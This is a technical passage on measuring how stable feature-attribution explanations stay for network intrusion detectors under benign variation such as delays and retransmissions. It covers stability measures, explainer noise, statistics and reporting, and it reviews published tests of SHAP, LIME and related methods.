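Explanation stability scores for two models are comparable only on the altered flows that pass the filter for both. When Guarino and colleagues trained their classifier on altered flows as well as clean ones, its F1 loss on MIRAGE-24 at the highest retransmission rate, with only resent copies visible, fell from 22% to 1%. Many difficult flows that fail the filter for the original model would pass it for this one, and its explanations might look less stable only because those flows were included.

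## Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Every pair of records that passes the acceptance filter has two explanations, and the tester needs a number for the difference between them. Take the example flow in which Rate and IAT were nearly tied, and suppose a delay changes its attributions like this:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| IAT | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Total size | 0.12 | 0.10 |
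| Std | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Min | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Max | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The detector's confidence drops from 70.3% to 70.1%. IAT replaces Rate as the top-ranked feature, and Std replaces Total size in third place. This change in ranking looks large or negligible, depending on the measure.

Researchers also define stability in different ways. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that requires similar inputs to have similar explanations, and another that requires explanations to change little when unimportant features vary slightly. The second definition would exclude this delay, which alters the two most important features, so a test of benign variation needs the first definition.

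### Sets, ranks and sizes

Tolay combined four measures. In the formulas below, φ stands for the attributions before the variation and φ′ for those after it.

Top-k Jaccard overlap compares T and T′, the sets of k features with the largest absolute attributions before and after:

J = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

With k = 3, the example has two shared features out of four, so J = 0.50. With k = 1, J is 0, and with k = 2, 4 or 5, it is 1. Because J depends on k, the sensible choice of k is the number of features the analyst will see. J does not reflect the order of features within the set or the size and sign of their attributions.

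Jaccard overlap also changes in coarse steps. With k = 5, replacing one feature leaves four shared features out of six distinct ones, or 0.667, and the next value down is 0.429. The median for Tolay's XGBoost model stayed at 0.667 even when he made the perturbations four times larger, although the mean fell. Overlap also depends on the number of features. Two random top-5 lists drawn from 39 features have an average overlap of about 0.075, but with only six features, the overlap can't fall below 0.667.

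A similar measure divides the number of shared features by k. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) call this the intersection size in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. The example's top three have an intersection size of 0.667 instead of 0.50, so "top-3 overlap" is ambiguous without a formula.

Spearman rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If dᵢ is the number of places that feature i has moved and n is the number of features, then

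ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Four features in the example each move one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Because ρ weights every place in the ranking equally, it is poorly suited to an analyst who reads only the top of the list. Swapping the top two of 39 features gives a ρ of 0.9998, whereas keeping the top nine in place and randomly shuffling the other 30, all with attributions near zero, gives an average ρ of about 0.55.

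Signed cosine similarity measures whether the two lists of attributions point in the same direction:

cos = Σ φᵢφ′ᵢ / (√Σ φᵢ² × √Σ φ′ᵢ²)

The cosine similarity for the example is 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. Large attributions dominate this measure. If three attributions change from 10, 1 and 0 to 10, 0 and 1, the second feature's entire attribution has moved to the third, but the cosine similarity is still 0.990. The measure also ignores scale, so doubling every attribution gives a similarity of 1 to the original.

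Normalised L1 change adds up the absolute changes and divides by the original total:

L1 = Σ |φᵢ − φ′ᵢ| / Σ |φᵢ|

The example gives 0.09/0.86 = 0.105. Dividing by the combined total of both explanations would give 0.053, so the denominator needs to be stated. A reordering and a change of scale can produce the same value. If every attribution grew by 10.5%, L1 would again be 0.105, even though the ranking would stay the same.

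More than one measure is worth using because some measures ignore the signs of attributions. In the two-tree ensemble, the delay reversed the sign of both attributions but left their sizes the same. Measures based on absolute values show no change, while the cosine similarity is −1 and the L1 distance is 2.

### Maximum sensitivity and relative stability

The four measures so far compare one pair of explanations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead look for the largest change near a record:

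maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

r is the radius of the neighbourhood, and the double bars denote a distance, usually Euclidean. The example's attributions move by √(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.048, which would be the maximum sensitivity if no other variation within the radius moved them further. In practice the tester draws random neighbours and takes the largest change found, which never exceeds the true maximum but may fall below it.

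An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, as Yeh and colleagues point out. The score also depends on the units of the attributions, so an explainer that produces smaller numbers looks more stable. The radius is even harder to interpret for network data. Kalakoti and colleagues scaled each alert feature to the range 0 to 1 and used a radius of 0.1 among neighbours with the same predicted class. If their alerts cover nearly the full range of port numbers, this radius lets a port number change by about 6,500, which no delay would cause. A tester can instead take the maximum over simulated delays and retransmissions.

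Relative stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so that a large disturbance is allowed a larger effect. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use proportional changes in both:

relative input stability = max ‖(φ − φ′)/φ‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

The outer maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class, the divisions are feature by feature, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. In the example, the proportional changes in the attributions are 10%, 11%, 17%, 9%, 0% and 0%, which combine to 0.24. If the delay lowers Rate by 2%, raises IAT by 2% and does not change the packet sizes, the input change is 0.028 and the ratio is about 8.5.

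Near-zero attributions can greatly inflate this number. If Max had started at 0.0001 and risen to 0.0011, a change too small to matter, the ratio would jump from 8.5 to about 350. An attribution of exactly zero, which is common for features that a tree never uses, makes the numerator undefined, because ε only keeps the overall denominator from being zero. Flow records also contain many zeros, such as the flags of a flow that doesn't use TCP, so the input term needs a rule for zeros too.

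Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the predicted class stays the same. They propose two more versions, which divide by the change in a neural network's internal representation or in its raw output. The output version suits this kind of test badly because the acceptance filter keeps only pairs with nearly the same output, which makes the denominator small. In the example, a score change of 0.01 gives a ratio of 24, and a score change of 0.001 would give 240 for the same change in the explanation.

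| Measure | Value for the example | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 Jaccard | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.50 | 1 |
| Spearman, on absolute attributions | 0.886 | 1 |
| Signed cosine | 0.994 | 1 |
| Normalised L1 change | 0.105 | 0 |
| Euclidean change, as in maximum sensitivity | 0.048 | 0 |
| Relative input stability | 8.5 | 0 |

### Ties and near-zero attributions

Sorting software often breaks ties between features by column order. If only three features have nonzero attributions in a tree's explanation, a top-5 list also includes two arbitrary features with attributions of zero. The same two may appear in both explanations' lists and inflate the overlap. Leaving zeros out of the lists avoids this. For Spearman's correlation, tied features should each get the average of their ranks, and the tester should compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, because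 the shortcut formula above is exact only without ties.

The tolerance for treating two attributions as tied is a matter of judgement. Suppose the tester decides beforehand that attributions within 0.05 of each other count as tied. Rate and IAT then share first place both before and after the delay, Total size and Std share third, and Min and Max share fifth. Spearman correlation rises from 0.886 to 1. The Jaccard overlap of the top-3 lists rises from 0.50 to 1 if each list includes every feature tied for third. A wide tolerance can hide real changes, so the tester should base it on the explainer's noise or on a difference too small to affect the analyst, and should also report the results without it.

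### Attention weights

Measures for probability distributions also work for attention weights. Total variation distance is the share of attention that has moved:

TV = ½ Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ|

It runs from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Hu and colleagues used for attention, compares each set of weights with their average m = (a + a′)/2:

JS = ½ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ a′ᵢ ln(a′ᵢ/mᵢ)

Terms with a weight of zero count as zero, and the maximum JS is ln 2, about 0.69. When the weights 0.73 and 0.27 in the three-packet example swap, TV is 0.46 and JS is 0.11.

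If the weights move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.71 and 0.29, TV is 0.02 but JS is 0.00025, because JS shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. The average JS can therefore be low even when there are many modest shifts. Both measures give the same value whether weight moves to the next packet or to the far end of the flow, and neither shows whether the most heavily weighted packet has changed.

Hu and colleagues replaced words without adding or removing any, so they could compare weights position by position. A retransmission makes this impossible. In the earlier example, the network resends the first packet and the weights become 0.42 for the original, 0.42 for the copy and 0.16 for the second packet. The distance depends on how the tester matches the packets:

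| Matching rule | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| By position, with a zero added to the shorter list | 0.31 |
| By packet, with the copy as a new packet | 0.42 |
| By packet, with the copy's weight added to the original's | 0.11 |
| Only packets present in both, rescaled to sum to one | 0 |

Matching by position should be ruled out because it compares unrelated packets. Adding the copy's weight to the original's makes the most sense for an analyst who wants to know which content the model attended to. The copy should stay separate if a system raises an alert when a single weight passes a threshold. The rescaled version shows whether the other packets kept their relative weights. They did here, so the whole shift comes from the extra packet's share.

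A lost packet counts as having zero weight afterwards, so TV is at least the weight that packet had before. If the second packet is lost, TV is at least 0.27, however steady the rest of the attention is. The rescaled comparison is again useful, because it is zero if the remaining packets keep their scores. A packet that an insertion pushes past the model's input limit should also count as lost.

To match packets reliably, the tester can number them before altering the trace, give each copy the same number as its original, and keep the numbers out of the model's input. In two real captures of the same TCP connection, direction, sequence number and payload length usually identify a packet and its copies.

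### The explainer's own noise

These numbers are hard to interpret unless the tester knows how much the explanation changes when the record stays the same. Warnecke and colleagues measured this by running each explainer several times on the same input and averaging the intersection size over pairs of runs. They call this property "stability", though most people would call it repeatability. With LEMNA, an explainer designed for security applications, some of the most relevant features of a PDF document in one run had very little relevance in the next.

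A full comparison has four steps:

1. Run the explainer on the unaltered record, for example 20 times with different random seeds, and compute the chosen measure for all 190 pairs of runs.
2. Do the same for the altered record.
3. Compute the measure between runs on the unaltered record and runs on the altered one.
4. Subtract the average of the first two results from the third.

If the L1 distance averages 0.06 between runs on either record and 0.105 between runs on different records, the excess is 0.045. This subtraction understates changes that are small compared with the noise. Averaging the attributions over many runs before comparing them is more sensitive, but it measures the change in an averaged explanation, which an analyst with a single run never sees.

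Noise can easily change the top feature. Suppose the attributions of Rate and IAT vary independently between runs, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and Rate's true attribution is 0.02 higher. IAT then ranks first in about 24% of runs on the unaltered flow, and two runs disagree about the top feature 36% of the time. A tester who found a new top feature in 40% of the delayed flows would be measuring mostly the explainer's noise. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.004, and the order then almost never reverses by chance.

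A fixed random seed can hide this noise, because repeated runs then give identical results even if another seed would produce a different ranking. When Tolay repeated part of his test with the seed fixed, the results matched exactly. TreeSHAP had no noise in the first place, but an exact match from LIME would show only that the program had reused the same random numbers.

Seeds are still useful if the tester varies them between repetitions. Using the same seed for both records in a pair cancels some of the sampling noise, and repeating the comparison with 20 seeds shows how much the result depends on the seed. The seeds should also control any random selection of background data. Attention weights need no repeated sampling, but the tester should check that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, is turned off.

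### Averages, worst cases and confidence intervals

Two explainers with the same mean top-5 Jaccard of 0.90 can behave very differently. One might replace a single top-5 feature in 30% of flows and change nothing in the rest, while another replaces all five in 10% of flows, which is much worse for an analyst. Medians can hide large changes even more than means do. For Tolay's decision tree, the median L1 change over all pairs was 0.037, while the mean over flows was 0.162, so a minority of large changes must account for much of the average. The tester should report the mean, a high percentile of change such as the 95th, and the share of flows with a harmful change.

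Worst-case scores depend on how many variations are tested. If 2% of possible delays cause a harmful change in a flow's explanation, a random sample of ten delays will include at least one of them 18% of the time, and a sample of 100 will do so 87% of the time. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of samples.

Scores from altered versions of the same flow aren't independent, because a flow with two nearly tied features is likely to be unstable under all of them. Suppose a test has 100 flows with five variations each, and scores within a flow have a correlation of 0.6. The 500 scores are then about as informative as 500/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 147 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if all 500 were independent is too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

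Tolay solved this by averaging the scores within each original record and then bootstrapping the records. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, with replacement, and recomputes the mean. He did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the means as the interval. Flows can also be related to each other. If one attack tool produced 5,000 nearly identical flows, the tester should resample whole attacks or capture sessions.

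The bootstrap fails when a test finds no harmful changes, because every resample then has none either and the interval has zero width. With n independent flows and no harmful changes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful changes is about 3/n, so finding none in 100 flows is still compatible with a rate of 3%.

### Setting a pass mark

Warnecke and colleagues ask for an intersection size above 1 − ε, "for some small threshold ε", but do not give a value for ε. No single value would suit every test, since a score of 0.667 can mean that one feature out of many was replaced, or it can be the worst possible result when there are only six features. The pass mark has to depend on how the explanation will be used and on the harmful changes the tester has listed for that use.

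For example, suppose a dashboard shows three features per alert, and its analysts handle 200 alerts a day. They treat Rate and IAT as one kind of evidence (timing), and Total size and Std as another (packet size). A failure is a change in the kinds of evidence shown, so the example flow passes despite its top-3 Jaccard of 0.50. If the team accepts one failure a day and assumes, as a worst case, that benign variation affects every alert, the highest tolerable failure rate is 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this requires testing at least 600 independent flows without a failure.

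A blocking system needs a different rule, such as requiring that no simulated delay produce a filter that blocks more than ten additional benign flows. This limit applies to the worst case, so the tester should report how many delays they tried.

Three controls help to interpret the score:

- The explainer's noise on unaltered records shows the best result that single runs could achieve.
- A random ranking shows the worst. Agarwal and colleagues included random importances as a control in their experiments.
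- The same measure applied to unrelated flows shows whether the explanations distinguish between records at all. If an attack and a video call have a top-5 overlap of 0.90, the same score for a delayed packet is no achievement.

A method that gives the same explanation for every input would pass any stability threshold, so the test needs a separate check of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one measure of stability and one of faithfulness. They also recommend a sanity check, such as replacing the model's learned weights with random values, which should change the explanation substantially. They warn against relying on a single faithfulness measure, because a method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

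### What a test report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model, the explainer and the evidence. The list below adapts it to network traffic and adds what a reader needs to judge the variations and the statistics.

- **Use:** who or what will act on the explanation, which changes count as harmful, and the pass mark, with confirmation that the tester set it before seeing the results.
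- **Model:** its type, training data and accuracy, and the output being explained, such as the log-odds of an attack.
- **Features:** what counts as one feature, any grouping, and whether the display uses signed or absolute values.
- **Explainer:** the method and software version, the baseline or background data, how it fills in unknown features, and the number of samples or integration steps. For attention, the layer and head, or how the tester averaged them.
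- **Noise:** the number of repeated runs, the seeds, and the measured change on unaltered records.
- **Variations:** their type, size and source, whether the tester altered packets or flow records, and the exporter's version and timeouts.
- **Acceptance:** the validity rules, the limits on changes in confidence and log-odds, the number of candidates, and the number rejected for each reason.
- **Measures:** the formula for each, including k and any denominator, the treatment of ties and zeros, and the rule for matching packets.
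- **Results:** the number of flows and variations per flow, the mean, a high percentile and the share of harmful changes, with intervals and the unit that the tester resampled.
- **Controls:** the scores for random rankings and unrelated flows, a faithfulness measure and a sanity check.
- **Known weaknesses:** conditions that could distort the explanations, such as strongly correlated features.

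## What tests on intrusion detectors have found

Published tests of explanations differ mainly in what the researchers change between explanations. Some researchers change nothing and rerun the explainer. Others alter the input slightly and keep only the cases in which the class stays the same, or attack the classifier and examine how the explanation changes. Tolay's experiment comes closest to benign variation. Slight noise replaced at least one of XGBoost's five most important features in half or more of his cases. For a decision tree and a random forest, it left the top five intact in at least half of the cases.

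### Running the explainer again

In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues tested six explainers on neural networks that detect malware and vulnerable code, so none of the inputs were network traffic. They ran each explainer three times on the same inputs and measured what share of the top ten features two runs had in common. For Android bytecode, where the inputs are very long, they compared the top 50.

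| Classifier | Inputs per sample | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, from app properties | Thousands | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Malicious PDF documents | 135 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Android malware, from bytecode | Up to 520,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Vulnerable source code | 50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All three explainers in the table rely on random samples, and each repeated fewer than half of its top features between runs. The other three (simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation) perform a fixed calculation and scored 1.00 throughout.

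These numbers are a good reason to measure an explainer's noise, but they don't reliably indicate how much noise to expect with flow records. In three of the four systems, LIME and LEMNA had only 500 altered copies from which to estimate the importance of 135 or more features. Explaining a flow record with 39 features takes fewer copies. Rankings of fewer features also agree more by chance. Two random top-ten lists share 26% of their features on average when there are 39 to choose from, but only 7% when there are 135.

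El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured repeatability directly on network traffic, explaining a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four intrusion datasets. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all had a repeatability of 1.0, although SHAP had scored low in the 2019 study. Only some versions of SHAP draw random samples, so an explainer's name alone isn't enough to tell whether it is repeatable.

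LIME's results were much less regular. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with a protocol-aware version, which repairs LIME's altered copies to obey rules about network traffic. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the top features of repeated runs.

| Dataset | Classifier | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Neural network | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| | Random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
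| | XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| | Random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| | XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the six settings in which standard LIME had a perfect repeatability score of 1.00 and the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. In the other six settings, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against 0.31. The protocol rules brought LIME's repeatability to roughly the same level on all four datasets, while the standard version ranged from 0.15 to 1.00.

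A perfect score could mean that LIME found the same real pattern each time, but it could also mean that LIME found nothing. If a classifier gives all the altered copies the same score, every coefficient is zero, and software that breaks ties by column order will return the same list in every run. Warnecke and colleagues saw SHAP return only zeros for a benign Android app because too few of the altered copies changed the app's class. Alternatively, the program may have reused its random seed on two of the datasets. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the seeds, the number of runs or the length of the top-feature lists, and they say that finding the cause would require the altered copies and the spread of the model's scores.

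### Domain blindness

The protocol-aware version is based on the idea that explainers often query a model about traffic that cannot exist. LIME might take a UDP flow and give it a SYN flag, which only TCP packets have. The model scores this impossible record, and the score affects the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call a procedure domain-blind when its result can change with the model's responses to rule-breaking records.

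Suppose two detectors give identical scores to every flow that a network could produce, but one would also add 2.0 to the score of any UDP flow with a SYN flag. Such flows don't occur in real traffic because UDP has no SYN flag. An explainer that queries them anyway will list the SYN flag as important for that detector and irrelevant for the other.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the explainer stays within the rules. Run the explainer on both detectors with the same record and the same random numbers. The first query is the same in both runs. If it is a valid record, both detectors return the same answer, so the next query is also the same, and so on until the two runs end with the same explanation. For explainers that sometimes break the rules, the proof gives a limit:

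probability that the explanations differ ≤ min(Λ₁, Λ₂)

Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the probabilities that a run on the first and second detectors, respectively, includes at least one invalid query. The limit is useful only if invalid queries are extremely rare. If each of 500 altered copies has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, a run has a 99.3% chance of including at least one invalid copy.

Gradient methods need a stronger condition, because two models can have the same scores on all valid records but different slopes. For example, UDP flows have no SYN flags, so if v is the number of SYN flags, the functions f = 0 and g = v are both 0 on every real UDP flow. But the slope with respect to v is 0 for f and 1 for g, so a gradient explainer gives v no importance in f and some in g.

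The theorem shows that impossible records can distort an explanation, but the experiments don't show how often they do. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't log the queries, so nobody knows what share of standard LIME's altered copies broke the rules. Their version of LIME both draws discrete features from training records that share the copy's protocol and repairs the result, and either change could account for the difference in repeatability. The repaired copies may still be unrealistic, because a copy can satisfy the rules without resembling any recorded flow. The protocol that LIME draws for a copy can also differ from that of the flow it is explaining.

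The audit also measured faithfulness, by replacing the highest-ranked features with their average values and correlating the fall in the model's score with the size of the attributions. Switching to the protocol-aware version reversed the sign of this correlation in five of LIME's 12 settings. In four of the five it went from positive to negative. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30. These reversals do not necessarily count against the protocol-aware version, because the measure has the same weakness that the audit was meant to fix. Replacing one feature with its average and leaving related features alone can produce an impossible record, so a low correlation may reflect the model's behaviour on traffic it would never see.

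In another part of the audit, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations per dataset, each configuration combining a classifier with an explainer. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was only 0.26 to 0.31. Pairs of protocol-aware configurations agreed more closely than pairs of standard ones (0.37 against 0.22). Some of that agreement comes from shared design choices. For example, the protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the same neural network and choose their reference records by the same rule, and their rankings correlated at 0.91 or more on three datasets.

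A feature-reduction test showed that these datasets contain a lot of redundancy. El-Mahmoud and colleagues removed 85% of the input columns according to the protocol-aware SHAP ranking of the neural network's features, then retrained four types of classifier. The median loss in F1 was 0.68 percentage points. When they removed 90% using protocol-aware Integrated Gradients, the loss was 0.89 points. Evidently, many of the discarded features could have been given some of the credit for the predictions, which is one of the conditions under which rankings shift.

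None of these measurements involved a change in the traffic. An explainer with a repeatability of 1.0 can still give a different ranking after a network delay, as TreeSHAP did in the two-tree example.

### Slight noise that keeps the classification

Tolay used TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. He took 100 records from CICIoT2023, half benign and half attacks, and explained them with the decision tree, the random forest and the XGBoost model that he had trained. Only three of the records for each model were attacks that it had missed. His procedure had five steps:

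1. Measure the interquartile range of each feature (the width of the middle half of its values) in a validation set.
2. Add noise with a scale of 1% of that range to nine of the 39 features: the packet rate, the inter-arrival time, two measures of total size, and the minimum, maximum, average, standard deviation and variance of packet size. Leave flags, protocols and counts unchanged.
3. Clip the results so that no value is negative or outside the 0.5th to 99.5th percentile of the validation data.
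4. Generate ten altered versions of each record and accept up to five that keep the same class and move the model's confidence by no more than 0.05.
5. Compare the attributions before and after, and average the scores for each original record.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted pairs (of 500 possible) | 480 | 471 | 463 |
| Mean top-5 Jaccard | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.783 |
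| 95% interval | 0.845–0.886 | 0.863–0.907 | 0.763–0.804 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Mean signed cosine | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.955 |
| Mean normalised L1 change | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.189 |

The Jaccard scores are easier to interpret as the share of pairs in which the noise replaced a top-five feature. If it never replaced more than one, XGBoost's mean of 0.783 implies a share of about 65%, compared with 40% for the decision tree and 34% for the random forest. The true shares are lower if some pairs lost several features, but XGBoost's was at least half because its median score was 0.667, which corresponds to one replacement.

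The high Spearman correlations are weak evidence that the top of the list stayed the same. Tolay doesn't report how often the top feature changed, which is what matters for a dashboard that shows only one feature.

XGBoost's larger L1 change may partly reflect real changes in the score. Attributions for the decision tree and the random forest add up to a probability, so their total can change by at most 0.05 under Tolay's filter. XGBoost's attributions add up to log-odds, which can change by more under the same filter.

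The filter also removed some of the least stable cases. Two of the 100 records have no stability score for XGBoost because all ten versions of each changed its class or moved its confidence too far.

Tolay repeated the experiment with half and twice as much noise:

| Noise, as a share of the interquartile range | Measure | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Top-5 Jaccard | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.818 |
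| | L1 change | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.168 |
| 1% | Top-5 Jaccard | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.783 |
| | L1 change | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.189 |
| 2% | Top-5 Jaccard | 0.822 | 0.859 | 0.749 |
| | L1 change | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.216 |

More noise made every model's explanations less stable. Cutting the noise from 2% to 0.5% reduced the L1 change by 49% for the random forest, 41% for the decision tree and only 22% for XGBoost. If the attributions changed smoothly, the reduction would have been about 75%. Steps in the trees could explain part of the difference, because larger noise crosses many thresholds whose effects partly cancel. These results don't establish a level of noise below which XGBoost's top five features stop changing.

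Attack records behaved differently from benign ones:

| Model | L1 change, attack | L1 change, benign | Jaccard, attack | Jaccard, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.279 | 0.046 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Random forest | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.852 | 0.919 |
| XGBoost | 0.242 | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.793 |

In all three models, attribution sizes changed more for attacks than for benign traffic, and in the decision tree they changed six times as much. The list of top features was clearly less stable for attacks only in the random forest. XGBoost's full ranking was slightly more stable for attacks (a Spearman correlation of 0.968 against 0.953). Analysts mostly read explanations of alerts, so averages over both classes probably make attribution sizes look steadier than analysts would find them.

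### How far the noise resembles real traffic

Seven of the nine features that Tolay altered describe packet sizes or totals. A delayed packet can affect only the other two, the rate and the inter-arrival time. A retransmission does change totals and averages, but it also adds a packet. Tolay left the packet counts fixed, so his noise matches neither delay nor retransmission.

Tolay also added noise to each feature separately, which breaks the relations between them. Suppose Variance is the square of Std, as the names suggest, and the middle half of the records has Std values from 0 to 200. Variance then runs from 0 to 40,000 over the same records, and the noise has a scale of 2 for Std and 400 for Variance. A record with a Std of 10 and a Variance of 100 could end up with 12 and 500, although the square of 12 is 144. Zaro's attacks on flow records broke at least one identity in most altered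 flows even at the smallest setting, which suggests that such violations would be common. Tolay acknowledges that his perturbations aren't complete simulations of a protocol.

This could explain some of the results. Packets in a flood are often identical, so their minimum, maximum and average sizes are equal and the standard deviation is zero. If a tree has a threshold just above zero for Std, even the smallest upward noise could cross it. The attributions of attack records would then shift sharply, and reducing the noise would barely help, which is roughly the pattern Tolay found. He doesn't report which features caused the shifts, so this is only a conjecture. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with noise in the rate and inter-arrival time only, or to recompute Variance from Std and leave out records in which Std is zero.

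The simulation may exaggerate the instability by creating impossible combinations of values, but it may also understate it, because a real retransmission can move features by far more than 1% of their interquartile range. An operator could therefore see stability above or below the Jaccard scores of 0.78 to 0.89. The scores are good evidence that an explanation can change noticeably while the predicted class and confidence stay nearly the same, and that the size of the effect depends on the model.

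Tolay also tested only one explainer on one dataset, with "attack" as a single class. Floods made up 92% of the attack records in the raw data, while web attacks and password guessing together made up less than 0.1%. Removing duplicates changed those shares, but unless he balanced the attack types, which he doesn't mention, a sample of 50 attacks probably contains few or none of the rare ones. He doesn't report the overlap for unrelated flows, so it is unclear whether 0.87 is high.

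The paper is a single-author preprint, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. But Tolay has published his scripts, trained models and results, so others can check the calculations and try more realistic variations.

### Sensitivity in alert classification

Kalakoti and colleagues applied four explainers to their alert-sorting network and computed the maximum sensitivity of each on 2,000 test alerts. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among an alert's close neighbours.

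| Explainer | Maximum sensitivity (mean) | Standard deviation | Faithfulness correlation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.177 | 0.251 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.362 | 0.115 | 0.42 |

DeepLIFT was both the most stable explainer and the most faithful, so its stability doesn't seem to come from giving every alert the same explanation. The sensitivity scores are hard to compare across explainers because Kalakoti and colleagues did not correct for the size of each explainer's attributions. LIME's score also includes its own sampling noise, and because the score is the maximum over several neighbours, it tends to reflect the comparison that the noise affects most. The standard deviations for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were larger than their means, which suggests that a minority of alerts had much less stable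 explanations than the rest.

The inputs are another reason for caution. The network reads properties of groups of alerts rather than flow statistics, such as the signature that triggered the alerts, the number of alerts in the group and their similarity to earlier ones. A delayed packet usually changes none of these properties. Ordinary variation could still change how alerts are grouped, because the grouping uses a 60-second timeout. If a group ends after 60 seconds without a new alert, delaying the second of two alerts from 59 to 61 seconds after the first would put them in different groups. A test of benign variation would shift the times of the alerts and group them again. Kalakoti and colleagues instead used every neighbour within a fixed distance, whether or not a small delay could turn one alert group into the other.

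Broader evaluations often include stability among their criteria. *E-XAI* (Arreche, Guntur and colleagues, 2024) assessed SHAP and LIME on three intrusion datasets, according to Tolay's summary. Its six criteria had the same names as those used by Warnecke and colleagues: descriptive accuracy, sparsity, stability, efficiency, robustness and completeness. If the definitions are also the same, "stability" in *E-XAI* means agreement between repeated runs and "robustness" means resistance to deliberate manipulation, so neither would measure the effect of benign variation.

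Other studies present explanations of detectors without testing whether those explanations are stable. In his comparison of earlier work, Tolay found no explicit evaluation of stability in *Classification and Explanation for Intrusion Detection System Based on Ensemble Trees and SHAP Method* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2022) or *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection System* (Patil, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022). A plausible ranking from an accurate detector is not evidence that the ranking would stay the same if packets were retransmitted.

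### Changes meant to mislead the classifier

In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems under DeepFool Adversarial Conditions*, Munilla and Khammas (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on three neural networks and a random forest, using three datasets of traffic from connected devices. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that will push an input across the model's decision boundary. Tolay points out that these changes are meant to alter the model's decision, whereas his own filter rejects any change that does so.

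A low similarity score under DeepFool could come from a change of class, an unusually harmful alteration or an unstable explainer, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

In their audit, El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked a neural network with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same scaled amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. They then repaired the altered records to obey the protocol rules and compared the attributions with those of the original records. The table shows the average cosine similarity over four datasets. Attack size is the change in each feature as a share of its full range.

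| Explainer | Attack size 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Protocol-aware DeepLIFT | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Protocol-aware LIME | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

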